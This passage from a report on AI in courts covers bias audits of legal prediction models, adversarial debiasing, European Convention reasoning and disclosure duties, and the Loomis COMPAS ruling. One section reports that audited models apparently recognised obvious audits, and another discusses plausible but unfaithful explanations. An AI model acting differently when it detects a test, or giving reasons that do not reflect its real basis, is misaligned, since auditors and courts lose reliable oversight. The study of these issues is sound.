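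Santosh and colleagues next set out to train a model that could not easily use the distractions. They used adversarial training, in which parts of a model are trained against each other, because deleting words would not hide a text's length, and many details besides a state's name can identify it. One part, the feature extractor, turns a case into a list of numbers, and a classifier uses these numbers to infer the outcome. Other classifiers, called discriminators, are trained to infer from the same numbers which state the case concerns, how long the text is and which distracting words it contains.

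Each discriminator learns to guess as well as it can. The extractor learns to help the outcome classifier and frustrate the discriminators. In other words, training adjusts it to minimise

outcome error − λ₁ × state error − λ₂ × length error − λ₃ × word error

The minus signs reward the extractor when the discriminators fail, and each λ sets the weight given to that failure. Ideally, if two cases were against different states but otherwise similar, one could no longer tell from their numbers which state was which.

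The researchers tested whether this worked by comparing the paragraphs that most influenced each model with those an expert had marked as relevant. If the expert had marked ten paragraphs in a case, the researchers took the ten that most influenced the model and counted how many the expert had also marked. The table gives macro-F1 for the outcomes and the average percentage of matching paragraphs. Random choice would match 28 per cent of the expert's paragraphs in the first task and 37 per cent in the other two.

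| Task and measure | Original model | Paragraph numbers removed | Numbers removed and all three distractions suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation: macro-F1 | 81.2 | 82.7 | 81.5 |
| Any violation: match with expert | 29.7% | 31.5% | 34.5% |
| Which articles: macro-F1 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 58.1 |
| Which articles: match with expert | 40.1% | 41.9% | 46.0% |
| Which articles, given the applicant's complaints: macro-F1 | 68.2 | 67.3 | 69.3 |
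| Which articles, given the applicant's complaints: match with expert | 41.4% | 41.9% | 44.9% |

Outcome scores hardly changed, while agreement with the expert rose by between three and six points. This is encouraging because a court would not have to give up accuracy to get a model that relies less on irrelevant details. But the improvement is small and the evidence is thin. The expert marked only 25 test cases for the first task, and the other two tasks used 50. Even the best model gave most weight to the wrong paragraphs more than half the time. Santosh and colleagues suspect that it had come to rely on subtler distractions that their method did not detect. It is also unclear how high agreement with the expert could go, since nobody had measured how much several experts would agree with one another.

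Adversarial training also does not stop a model from relying on the subject of a case. In a newer dataset without inadmissible applications, the Court found a violation in 85 per cent of training cases where applicants complained of an unfair trial, but in only 31 per cent of those where they complained of discrimination. A model can therefore get most fair-trial cases right by recognising the topic and predicting a violation. The researchers included the third task for this reason. It gives the model the subject of the complaint, so the model gets no credit for recognising the topic and has to distinguish complaints that succeeded from those that failed.

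### Right outcomes on improper grounds

The models in the table had nearly the same outcome scores but relied on different parts of the text, so a court could not choose between them by accuracy alone. A court could never justify finding no violation by saying that the statement of facts is short, yet a model can reach the Court's answer on that ground. *On the relevance of algorithmic decision predictors for judicial decision making* (Bex and Prakken, 2021) argues that a prediction can help a judge in an individual case only if it comes with a legal justification, and that only the justification should matter. This seems right, because a judge can adopt a sound justification on its merits, and a good record of matching past outcomes does not repair an unsound one.

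Which data a model should use depends on its purpose. Medvedeva and colleagues deliberately kept place names in their data because some states are notorious for violating particular rights, so location helps to forecast the outcome. A lawyer advising a client may reasonably want that information, but a judge must not hold a state's record in other cases against it without evidence in the present one. Medvedeva and McBride mention a more extreme example, a study of asylum decisions that improved its predictions by adding data on the weather and the news. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, warns of a risk for lawyers too, since relying on such forecasts may encourage them to base their strategy on something other than the legal merits.

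A legal realist might reply that judges are also swayed by things they never put in writing. If so, models could help to reveal these influences, and Chalkidis and colleagues suggest using models to check whether decisions correlate with bias. If the weather helps to predict asylum decisions, that is a reason to investigate the decisions. But a decision-support tool trained on those decisions would present the same pattern to the next judge as advice.

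The harm can occur before the Court gives judgment. Aletras and colleagues proposed that the Court could use predictions to give priority to applications in which a violation seems likely. A model that had learned to associate short texts with "no violation" would move short applications down the queue. People without a lawyer may well write some of the shortest ones, and the registry could not detect the problem from the model's accuracy score.

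## Do legal models treat people differently by group?

A model's overall score can hide poor results for one group, so researchers test for group differences separately. Some divide real cases by a trait, such as the applicant's gender, and compare how well the model does in each group. Others change only that trait in a single case and check whether the output changes. A model that passes one of these tests can still fail the other.

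### What each test can miss

Comparing a model's performance across groups on real cases shows how well it works for the people who come to court, but different groups bring different cases. If women's cases are easier to classify, the model will score higher for women even if it does not use gender. Researchers also usually compare F1 scores, which do not show the direction of the errors. A model could have the same F1 for two groups while missing violations in one group's cases and predicting violations that did not occur in the other's.

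Changing only one trait in a case ensures that other differences between cases can't explain a change in the prediction. Suppose researchers change "he" to "she" in 1,000 cases and the predicted outcome changes in 40. If 35 of those changes are harsher for women, the model is probably responding to gender. If 20 are harsher and 20 more lenient, the model is unstable, which is a defect but not evidence of bias against women.

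This test ignores accuracy, so a model that refused everyone bail would pass it. *Judging by Appearances?* (2025) found something close to this when it tested models that process both images and text on bail decisions for Black and white men and women. All but one of the models were right less than half the time, and in every group they refused bail to most of the people who should have received it.

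Swapping a name or pronoun also leaves indirect clues. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) compared versions of consumer complaints that differed in style but not in facts. Two versions of the same complaint led to different decisions about money between 2.6 and 6.3 per cent of the time. Writing style often varies with education and first language, so a model that ignores names could still disadvantage some groups. For a vulnerability classifier, a changed output is not always a fault, because ethnicity can be part of the legal ground.

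### FairLex

Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022) built *FairLex*, the first large benchmark for comparing groups on real legal cases. It covers four court systems and ten traits, some of which describe the case or the court rather than a person. They trained small BERT-family models on older cases and tested them on newer ones. The table gives macro-F1 for the highest- and lowest-scoring groups.

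| Court and task | Trait | Highest | Lowest | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg: articles violated | Respondent state | Central and Eastern Europe, 70.2 | Other states, 48.7 | 21.5 |
| | Applicant's gender | Women, 60.6 | Men, 54.4 | 6.2 |
| | Applicant's age | Middle group, 59.7 | 35 or under, 46.2 | 13.5 |
| US Supreme Court: topic | Type of respondent | Organisations, 81.1 | Individuals, 74.9 | 6.2 |
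| | Direction of decision | Conservative, 80.8 | Liberal, 76.2 | 4.6 |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court: approved or dismissed | Language | French, 70.6 | Italian, 65.2 | 5.4 |
| | Area of law | Criminal, 83.4 | Public, 56.9 | 26.5 |
| | Region | Eastern Switzerland, 73.6 | Federation, 63.9 | 9.7 |
| Chinese criminal courts: severity of sentence | Region | Beijing, 66.8 | Sichuan, 56.4 | 10.4 |

The tenth trait was the defendant's gender in the Chinese cases. Scores for men and women were almost the same, although women made up only 8 per cent of the training cases. The paper's text gives the Strasbourg gender gap as 16.2 points, but the scores it reports differ by only 6.2. The gap between respondent states also differs in a second set of results, where it is about 17 points instead of 21.5.

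Much of the gap between states may come from the mix of cases. The category that the model handled worst made up 57 per cent of the test cases against other states, but only 7 per cent of those against Central and Eastern European states. An applicant suing France would still get a less reliable prediction than one suing Poland, but the country itself may not be the cause.

Scores for a single trait can also hide poor performance for groups defined by two traits. Macro-F1 was 35.1 for men complaining about states outside Central and Eastern Europe and 61.3 for women complaining about states in that region. The gender comparison also leaves out many applicants. Chalkidis and colleagues inferred gender from pronouns and similar words, and could do so for 5,694 of the 9,000 training cases.

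Newer models still show these gaps. *HALF* (Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues, 2025) gave the Strasbourg test to eight general-purpose language models. Among the five stronger ones, the gap between the two groups of states ranged from about 11 points for DeepSeek V3 to 21 for OpenAI's o4-mini. Gender gaps were at most about five points.

The three weakest models, small versions of Meta's Llama, had state gaps of only four or five points because they did badly for everyone. One of them, Llama 8B, had an average macro-F1 of about 25 across the two groups of states but received a fairness score of 0.78 out of 1. Claude 4 had an average of 59 and received a fairness score of 0.28. A court choosing by the fairness score alone would pick a nearly useless model.

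### Training methods that try to close the gaps

Chalkidis and colleagues also tested five training methods meant to make performance more equal across groups. The simplest shows the model the same number of cases from each group. Another is adversarial training, which earlier researchers used to hide the respondent state from a model. V-REx adds a penalty when the model's errors vary between groups, and IRM uses a different penalty for a similar purpose.

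The fifth method, Group DRO, focuses training on whichever group the model currently handles worst. Each group has a weight, and training minimises the weighted sum of the groups' errors. At each step, the method multiplies each group's weight by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of that group's error, then rescales the weights to add up to one. If two groups start with equal weights and have errors of 0.2 and 0.7, their new weights are about 0.38 and 0.62.

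The results were mixed:

| Trait | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: lowest group | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: lowest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strasbourg, respondent state | 53.2 | 44.9 | 55.0 | 49.8 |
| Strasbourg, gender | 57.5 | 54.4 | 56.3 | 55.0 |
| Strasbourg, age | 54.1 | 46.2 | 52.6 | 44.3 |
| Switzerland, language | 67.8 | 65.0 | 70.5 | 69.9 |
| Switzerland, area of law | 69.4 | 56.9 | 57.5 | 52.6 |
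| Switzerland, region | 69.7 | 63.9 | 67.7 | 60.2 |

Group DRO raised the lowest group's score for four of the ten traits and lowered it for the other six. It narrowed the differences between Swiss areas of law only by lowering scores, both on average and for the group it was supposed to help. Adversarial training similarly halved the small gap between liberal and conservative US Supreme Court decisions but cut the average score from 78 to 41. None of the methods was reliably better than ordinary training.

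*On the Interplay between Fairness and Explainability* (2023), a later study of Strasbourg cases and short biographies, is no more encouraging. It tried five methods and concluded that using a method to reduce bias was independent of getting a fairer model.

El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, tried to weaken a model's stereotypes about how warm or competent people are. The model was trained to identify which Convention articles an applicant had relied on. During training, they pushed apart its internal representations of words with opposite meanings on these two scales. The gap in how often the model flagged an article for texts with and without words about ethnic minorities fell only from 11.9 to 11.7 percentage points. The gap for gendered words rose from 14.9 to 15.6. A more conventional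 method using pairs such as "man" and "woman" did not reduce the gender gap either.

### A Czech parenting dispute

*Gender Bias in LLMs* (Harašta, Vašina and colleagues, 2026) asked four language models to apply Czech law to a single invented divorce and say how the parents should divide their time with the children. One version of the case called the parents Adam and Eve, and the other called them Parent 1 and Parent 2. The researchers then gave one parent one of nine problems, such as depression, heavy drinking, violence towards the other parent, or moving the children to Prague without consent.

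Each combination ran 20 times, which gave 720 runs per model (2 versions × 2 parents × 9 problems × 20). Of the 2,880 total runs, 2,494 produced a usable answer. The table shows the average percentage of time each model gave to the parent with the problem.

| Model | Adam | Parent 1 | Eve | Parent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 31.4 | 32.8 | 35.4 | 31.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 34.5 |
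| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.5 | 27.3 | 33.0 | 30.2 |
| Llama 3.3 | 37.7 | 38.5 | 40.7 | 41.6 |

All four models gave Eve more time than Adam, but Eve, like Parent 2, had taken parental leave and earned less. Isolating the effect of the names requires comparing the gap between Adam and Eve with the gap between Parent 1 and Parent 2. For Claude Haiku, the gap was about 18 points with names and 3 without. For Llama, it was 3 points either way, so the names seem to have made no overall difference.

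Claude's most striking answers need checking before anyone relies on them. When Eve had been violent towards Adam, the model gave her an average of 68 per cent of the parenting time, but it gave Parent 2 only 30 per cent for the same conduct. When Eve controlled the children's social contacts, she received 60 per cent and Parent 2 received 38. In both cases Eve's share is close to 100 minus Parent 2's, which could mean that the model or the researchers' script recorded the other parent's share by mistake. This is hard to rule out because the script generally did not keep the full text of successful answers.

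Harašta and colleagues describe the results as preliminary and report no tests of statistical significance. Repeating one scenario 20 times shows how much a model's answers vary, but not whether the pattern would appear in other families' cases, so the study mainly supports running a larger one.

### Larger tests

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran a far larger sentencing experiment in *LLMs on Trial*. They produced 177,100 versions of 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments by changing one detail at a time. The details covered 65 characteristics, including the defendant's sex and wealth, the judge's age and whether the court broadcast the trial. Legal experts excluded cases where the detail is legally relevant, as a defendant's occupation is in a bribery case. The models then had to choose a prison term.

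Fifteen of the 16 models ran with their randomness setting, called temperature, at zero. On average, changing a detail altered the sentence in more than 15 per cent of the documents. The researchers made 96 comparisons per model to see whether the changes went in a consistent direction. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about five of these would look significant by luck alone. The researchers calculated that 14 of the 15 models had a larger number of significant results than luck would explain. This calculation treats the comparisons as independent, although they reuse the same judgments, and it counts biases without measuring their size.

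Newer models did no better than older ones, but most of those tested were small or medium-sized and are now out of date. They were also poor at the task, giving sentences that differed from the real ones by more than five years on average.

More recent models look better in some tests. *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026) presented six models with two people who differed in traits such as race, gender and age. The models almost never distinguished between the two when a criminal justice question was normative (about how people should be treated), but most did when it was descriptive (about what happens in practice). When the two people differed only in race, Claude Opus 4.6 distinguished between them in 93 per cent of scenarios and GPT-5.5 in none.

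A model that accurately describes an unequal justice system is not necessarily biased. But the framing of a question can change the result so much that a registry would need to test a model with the exact question it planned to ask.

Clean results may also mean that the model has recognised the test. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. The method could detect bias, since it picked up disparities that the researchers had planted. But the models nearly always recognised an obvious audit. They rated two applications equal whether the only difference was race or a hobby. Being listed first helped an applicant as much as any demographic trait did.

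Real case files rarely come in identical pairs, so a more natural test may give different results. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) built 300 short criminal cases from the COMPAS data that ProPublica published. GPT-5.2 changed its decision more often on these cases than a group of 11 models did on invented ones. Both the cases and the models differed, so it is unclear which explains the result.

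Assigning a model a role can also affect how it treats different groups. In Wu (2026), *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, 20 models played jurors with different backgrounds and made 432,000 decisions. They were generally harsher towards defendants whose background was the opposite of the one they had been assigned. This is a good reason for courts not to give a model a personality, but it is weak evidence about models used without one.

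### Where the differences come from

Language models pick up associations from the text used in pretraining, their first stage of training. Hu and colleagues found that even details usually missing from Chinese judgments, such as sexual orientation, could affect sentences. Court records are therefore unlikely to be the only source of the bias.

The number of training cases doesn't fully explain why models score lower for some groups. Chalkidis and colleagues found that the smallest group had the lowest score for only four of their ten traits. Among Swiss areas of law, public law had the most training cases but the lowest score. They suggest that criminal law scored highest because Swiss courts decide criminal cases more uniformly. Collecting more cases may therefore help only some groups.

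A dataset's language can also affect whose cases it includes. FairLex's Strasbourg cases are in English, but the Court publishes some judgments only in French. An English-only dataset probably contains too few cases from countries such as France and Belgium. None of these studies measures the effect of this.

The labels are harder to correct because they record what judges did. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the models generally treated women more leniently where gender affected the sentence, and they tended to punish defendants with rural household registration more harshly. Earlier research had found both patterns in human decisions. The models that best matched real sentences were also the most biased, which suggests that they had learned the judges' habits along with the law.

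Something similar may have happened with the Czech divorce. Czech courts gave mothers sole custody in 86.6 per cent of cases in 2012 and 64.5 per cent in 2024, so a model trained on older material could favour mothers more than today's courts do. These figures leave out what each parent asked for and how the parents had shared care before, so they do not show that the courts were biased.

### What an audit should report

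An audit should first state how it defined the groups and how many cases each contains, including cases where the trait is unknown, because these details can change what a comparison means. El Kacemi and colleagues put a text in the "protected" gender group if it contained any of 40 gendered words, which produced groups of 931 and 69. The gender gap they report is therefore between texts that mention gender and texts that do not, rather than between women and men. They acknowledge that such keywords are an imperfect proxy for people. They left Article 14 out of their main conclusions because only 16 of the 1,000 test cases involved an allegation of discrimination.

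Every gap between groups needs a range of uncertainty. One common method, the bootstrap, draws thousands of random samples from the test cases, recalculates the gap each time and reports the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of results. This range accounts for chance in the choice of cases but not in training, so developers should also train the model several times. In the first run by El Kacemi and colleagues, their method seemed to improve accuracy slightly, but the average improvement disappeared over five runs.

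A test that finds no changes should also report a range for the true rate. If changing a name alters none of 300 outputs, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, because a test of that size would show no changes about 5 per cent of the time at that rate (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). With only ten cases, the true rate could be as high as 26 per cent. A court that handles 30,000 applications a year would want the larger test, since an error rate of 1 per cent would affect 300 applications.

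When auditors test a model by changing a person's trait, they should also check how often the output changes when they run the same text twice, swap the order of the parties or change an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. If it changes just as often, the model is unstable, and the audit has not found bias. The audit should also include borderline cases. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models and found that bias mostly appeared when it was unclear how serious an incident was, so an audit of only easy cases would have missed most of it.

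The report should give each group's recall and precision as well as the gap between groups, since some training methods narrow the gap by making the model worse for everyone. It should also state how many comparisons the auditors planned, so that readers know how many significant results to expect by chance. The auditors should record the exact model version and instructions and keep the full outputs. Without these, nobody can check a surprising result like Claude's answers about Eve, or repeat the audit after the supplier changes the model.

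## What explanation does a court owe the parties?

A court has to give the parties reasons for its decision, but it is less clear whether it must also explain the software that helped produce it. Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, found no case law by the end of 2025 on what the right to a fair trial requires when judges use AI. For now, lawyers have to reason from older rulings about unexplained judgments, undisclosed documents and expert opinions, and specify what kind of explanation they are asking for.

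### Causes, reasons and justifications

Suppose a national court uses a classifier to find urgent complaints from vulnerable prisoners. A man with epilepsy complains that the prison has kept him in isolation for months. The model does not flag his complaint, so it waits in the ordinary queue. If his lawyer asks why, the court could give three different answers.

The court's explanation could describe what caused the classifier's output. For example, an application might have scored 0.41 against a threshold of 0.50 mainly because it was only one page long, when the same facts spread over four pages would have scored 0.55.

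The court could instead give a reason, such as "the application does not describe a condition that requires special care". A language model can write a sentence like this in seconds, whether or not the prisoner's medical condition affected the score.

The court could instead give a legal justification. It might say that the man's seizures are rare, that he receives his medication and that a nurse sees him every day, so his case is no more urgent than other prisoners'.

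The length of an application cannot justify the model's output, but the court might still be able to justify the result on medical grounds that the model did not use.

ADELE, a pilot system for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict outcomes, but it gives only a general description of how it works and does not explain individual predictions. INACIA, a Brazilian system, uses a large language model to sort cases into "grounded in law", "not grounded in law" and "inconclusive", and writes specific reasons for each choice. A party would probably find INACIA's reasons more useful, but they are produced after the classification and may not reflect what caused it.

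### The duty to give reasons

The Strasbourg Court treats reasons as part of a fair hearing under Article 6 of the Convention, although the article does not mention them. In *H. v Belgium* (1987), a disbarred lawyer applied to rejoin the profession, which the law allowed only in "exceptional circumstances". The bar council refused, saying there were none, without explaining why the circumstances he had described did not qualify. The Court found a violation. It considered reasons especially necessary because neither the law nor earlier decisions indicated what "exceptional" meant. Vulnerability is similarly undefined, so a bare statement that a prisoner is not vulnerable would have much the same defect.

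In *Ruiz Torija v Spain* (1994), a tenant facing eviction argued that the landlord had sued too late. An appeal court ordered the eviction without mentioning this argument, so nobody could tell whether it had rejected the argument or overlooked it. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 6, although it said that courts need not answer every argument in detail and that the extent of the duty to give reasons varies with the type of decision. In its guide to Article 6 in civil cases, the Court says that parties can expect "a specific and express reply" to submissions that are decisive for the outcome.

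Some juries give no reasons for their verdicts. Richard Taxquet was convicted of murdering a Belgian politician after a jury answered "yes" to four questions about him. In *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that juries need not give reasons if the accused can understand the verdict in some other way, for example from the indictment and precise questions to the jury. The Court found that the questions about Taxquet were too vague for this and that his right to a fair trial had been violated.

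A court could draw only a weak comparison between a classifier's output and a jury's unexplained verdict. A jury decides after a hearing at which the accused can answer the evidence, while a classifier may sort an application before anyone has read it.

These cases probably do not entitle the prisoner to detailed reasons for his place in the queue. His position would be stronger at the hearing. If he argued that his vulnerability shifted the burden of proof to the state, and the case depended on this, the judge would have to answer the argument and could not do so by pointing out that the software had not flagged him.

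### Seeing and answering the output

Parties also have a right to influence the decision before the court makes it. Under the adversarial principle, they must be able to see and comment on evidence and observations submitted to influence the court. The European Court of Human Rights applies this principle to opinions that judges obtain on their own initiative, and to important opinions from state institutions even if these are not binding. Whether the material affected the decision is "of little consequence". In *Ferreira Alves v Portugal (No. 3)* (2007), the Court found a violation because a party had not seen a lower court's note to the appeal court, although the note contained no new facts or arguments.

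Suppose the judge in the prisoner's case sees "no vulnerability detected" on the screen but never mentions it in the judgment. Under the reasoning in these cases, the duty to disclose it still applies, because only the parties may decide whether a document calls for a reply, and they cannot decide that if they don't know the document exists.

The court could respond that the output is an internal working document. In *Marc-Antoine v France* (2013), the Strasbourg Court held that the parties had no right to see a reporting judge's draft decision, because it was part of the court's own preparation of the judgment. *Judicial Impartiality and Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Article 6* (Stolper, 2026) is about impartiality rather than disclosure, but its distinction between two roles for AI is useful here. AI can work like a court officer, who finds documents and manages the file,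 or like an Advocate General, who gives the EU's Court of Justice a reasoned but non-binding opinion on how to decide a case.

The case for showing software's output to the parties is much stronger when the output is an opinion on a disputed question, such as "no vulnerability detected", than when it directs the judge to the page about epilepsy, as a court officer would. The distinction is not perfectly clear, since a clerk may also recommend an outcome in a private memo. But a clerk is part of the court, whereas a classifier often introduces an assessment that an outside company built from other people's cases.

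The right has limits. The Strasbourg Court has dismissed complaints about undisclosed documents that contained nothing new and clearly had no influence, especially where the national court said it had not taken them into account. A judge might try to rely on this by stating in every judgment that the classifier's output played no part. That would be hard to believe if the court had paid for the software to help judges decide.

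Seeing the output may not be enough for a party to respond to it. In *Cangı and Others v Türkiye* (2023), the Court found a violation because the applicants could not examine the materials on which the main experts had based their conclusions. By analogy, the prisoner should at least be able to see which text the model processed, since a scanning error could have removed the paragraph about his seizures. The Council of Europe's handbook goes further, saying that parties should know the system's role, its criteria and its possible effect on the outcome, and that they will probably need to be able to challenge its scientific validity, biases and errors.

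The handbook is guidance rather than a ruling. The closest Strasbourg case is *Sigurður Einarsson and Others v Iceland* (2019), in which prosecutors had used eDiscovery software to search a large collection of data and the defendants complained that they could not search it themselves. The Court accepted that denying access to some of the data raised an issue under Article 6. It found no violation, partly because the prosecutors did not know what was in the full collection either, and partly because the defendants had never formally asked a court for access. A lawyer who suspects that a classifier has influenced a case should therefore make a formal request and keep a record of it.

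A judge who simply accepted the output would create a more serious problem. In *Chevrol v France* (2003), France's highest administrative court treated a minister's opinion on whether a treaty applied as binding, and the applicant had no chance to challenge it. The Strasbourg Court held that the French court had not exercised full jurisdiction, which requires a court to decide for itself the questions of fact and law that matter to a case.

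### State v Loomis

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) is the best-known ruling on a score that nobody in the courtroom could explain. Prosecutors said Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of trying to flee a traffic officer and using a car without its owner's consent. The plea agreement still allowed the judge to consider the shooting charges at sentencing.

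The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment that rated Loomis high risk on all three scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

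Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process, the American constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. He made three arguments:

- **Accuracy.** The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was right.
- **Individual treatment.** The score described how a group of similar people behaved, but he was entitled to a sentence based on his own case.
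- **Gender.** COMPAS took his sex into account.

The court rejected all three. On accuracy, it noted that Loomis had received the same report as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, such as his 12 previous arrests. He could correct mistakes in the answers and argue that other evidence showed the scores to be wrong. This answer deals with false information but not with a bad formula. Loomis could have proved that the report gave the wrong number of arrests, but he had no way to show that COMPAS gave the correct number too much weight.

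On individual treatment, the court agreed that letting a score based on group data decide the sentence could raise a due process problem. It quoted the state's corrections department, which said a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and failures under supervision could score medium or high for risk of violence without ever having committed a violent offence. But the court thought a score considered alongside other factors could give a judge fuller information.

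Secrecy also affected the argument about gender, because the two sides could not agree on how COMPAS used it. Loomis believed the tool might count being male as a risk factor, while the state said it only compared men with other men. The court held that using gender made the tool more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown the judge relied on gender.

All the justices who took part agreed that judges may consider COMPAS, within limits. They may not use it to decide whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence should be, and it may not be the determining factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Pre-sentence reports that include a COMPAS assessment must state these limits and warn that:

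- the company has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores;
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals;
- some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS rates too many minority offenders as high risk;
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin, and such tools need constant monitoring and updating;
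- its developers designed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

The trial judge had not received most of these warnings. The court upheld the sentence anyway, because the judge later said it would have been the same without COMPAS, a claim nobody can check. Judges must also have independent reasons for the sentence. If those reasons are enough to support it, the judge does not need the score, but the written reasons may not reveal whether the score changed the judge's mind.

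Two justices wrote separately. Chief Justice Roggensack stressed that judges may "consider" COMPAS but may not "rely" on it. That distinction will be hard to apply to a judge who mentions a score while ruling out probation. Justice Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record. She added that the Supreme Court had not understood COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked both lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet they had refused a brief from the company that made it.

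The US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal in June 2017. Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* argues that due process should not depend on whether a secret assessment was "determinative".

The Kansas Court of Appeals gave a defendant more access that same month in *State of Kansas v. John Keith Walls* (2017). A questionnaire-based risk tool called the LSI-R had rated Walls high risk, and the trial judge put him under a stricter form of probation. Walls objected that he had no record of violence and no drug or alcohol problem. His lawyer received only a cover page with total scores for broad topics, and the judge refused to release the questions, the answers and the points for each.

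The appeals court held that the refusal violated a Kansas statute and due process. State law allowed the stricter probation only for people whom the LSI-R rated moderate risk or higher, so the judge had to rely on the score, and Walls was entitled to challenge it. The court ordered that Walls be resentenced with full access to the assessment.

The ruling departs only partly from *Loomis*. Walls gained access to the points for each answer, which Loomis never had for COMPAS. But the court excluded proprietary material from its order, because Walls had not asked for any, and it did not discuss *Loomis*. The opinion is also unpublished, which limits its value as precedent. A Kansas defendant who wanted a company's secret formula would still have to persuade a court to order its disclosure.

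### Interpretable models or human reasons?

In 2019, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made a more radical proposal. As Metikoš and van Domselaar explain, she argues that criminal courts should predict reoffending only with interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly. The usual alternative is to keep a complex model and add an explanation afterwards. One popular method, LIME, makes small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. For the prisoner's application, it might delete "seizures", then "isolation", and show which deletion changed the output more.

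Rudin calls the results approximations rather than explanations. They may hold for one case but not for the next, and several conflicting accounts can fit the same model equally well. A prisoner who received an inaccurate account might spend the hearing disputing a factor that barely affected the score.

The main objection to simple models is weak for risk scores. The objection is that they may be less accurate, because complex models can find patterns that people would miss. But Justice Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of previous arrests) did as well as COMPAS. A defendant could check a formula like that by hand.

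The objection is stronger for classifiers that process whole case files, because a strict rule would exclude every large language model, and these are the most promising tools for recognising vulnerability in unfamiliar wording. Simpler models can sometimes perform about as well, as the word-based one did in Medvedeva and colleagues' tests on communicated cases. But a list of thousands of word weights would not mean much to a prisoner, even if an expert could follow it. Interpretable models can also cost more to develop.

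Even a perfectly interpretable model shows only what caused its output. If the cause were a postcode, the defendant would know what to object to, but the court would still lack a justification for its decision.

Others conclude that the court should focus on the judge's reasons and not worry about how the model works. Nobody can inspect a judge's mind either. The Wisconsin Supreme Court noted that decisions about treatment and supervision have often depended on a judge's intuition, and Stolper observes that unconscious bias is difficult to spot in individual judgments. The law deals with this by requiring reasons that the parties can test on appeal, however the judge actually reached the decision. Bex and Prakken likewise hold that only the legal justification should matter. A model is in one respect easier to examine than a judge, because researchers can change one word in a file and run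 the model again.

This argument has weaknesses, although it is true that courts have never had to disclose every cause of a decision. A judge may change position after hearing the parties, while a classifier usually produces its output without argument from either side. Metikoš and van Domselaar also point out that an error in a widely used system affects many litigants at once, so it can do more harm than one mistaken judge. Nobody can publish a judge's thought process, but part of a model's opacity is avoidable because a court can refuse to buy a tool whose formula is secret.

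Relying on human reasons also works only if a human has given some. A lawyer who confirms or rejects the model's flag on an application can record a reason that the applicant can dispute. But if the model does not flag the prisoner with epilepsy, his application may go unread for months, and until someone reads it there are no human reasons to rely on. An interpretable model would help him only if he knew the model existed.

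Rudin's position seems right for risk scores, because a simple formula appears to be nearly as accurate and a person's liberty is at stake. A court could reasonably use a more complex model to sort case files if it told applicants about the tool, showed them the output and the text behind it, and let them ask a person to reconsider. That person would then owe the prisoner a justification based on his health and the conditions of his isolation. Some EU legislation gives people a separate right to an explanation, but Article 6 alone is enough to justify these steps.

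## Do the reasons a model gives match legal reasons?

A court that has to justify its decisions might want to take some of its reasons from the model. To get those reasons, developers can calculate how much each word contributed to a score, train a model to select the paragraphs it relies on, ask a language model to write out its reasoning, or build a model from legal rules. In tests on European Court of Human Rights cases, the words and paragraphs highlighted by the first two methods often differed from those a lawyer would choose. Language models write far more convincing reasons, but it is hard to tell whether those reasons had much influence on the answer.

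### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it identifies what drove the model's output, and plausible if it convinces a human reader. Some models of Strasbourg cases learned to infer the outcome from paragraph numbers, which start lower in applications that the Court declared inadmissible. Suppose such a model predicts "no violation" in a prisoner's case. An explanation that highlighted the number 2 at the start of the facts would be faithful, but no lawyer would accept it as a reason. One that highlighted a sentence about the prisoner's daily visits from a doctor would be plausible but unfaithful. The unfaithful explanation is more dangerous in court because it gives the judge no reason to look further.

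Researchers cannot observe a model's reasons directly, so they usually test the passages highlighted as its reasons in two ways. To test sufficiency, they give the model only those passages and check whether its output stays about the same. To test comprehensiveness, they delete those passages and check whether the output changes. If a model scores a case at 0.90, good highlights might produce a score of 0.85 on their own, and removing them might lower the score to 0.30.

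These tests are imperfect. A case file with parts removed is unlike the model's training data, so the model's score may fall for that reason alone. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that different tests rest on different assumptions and that their results can vary with the task and the model.

### Attributing a score to words

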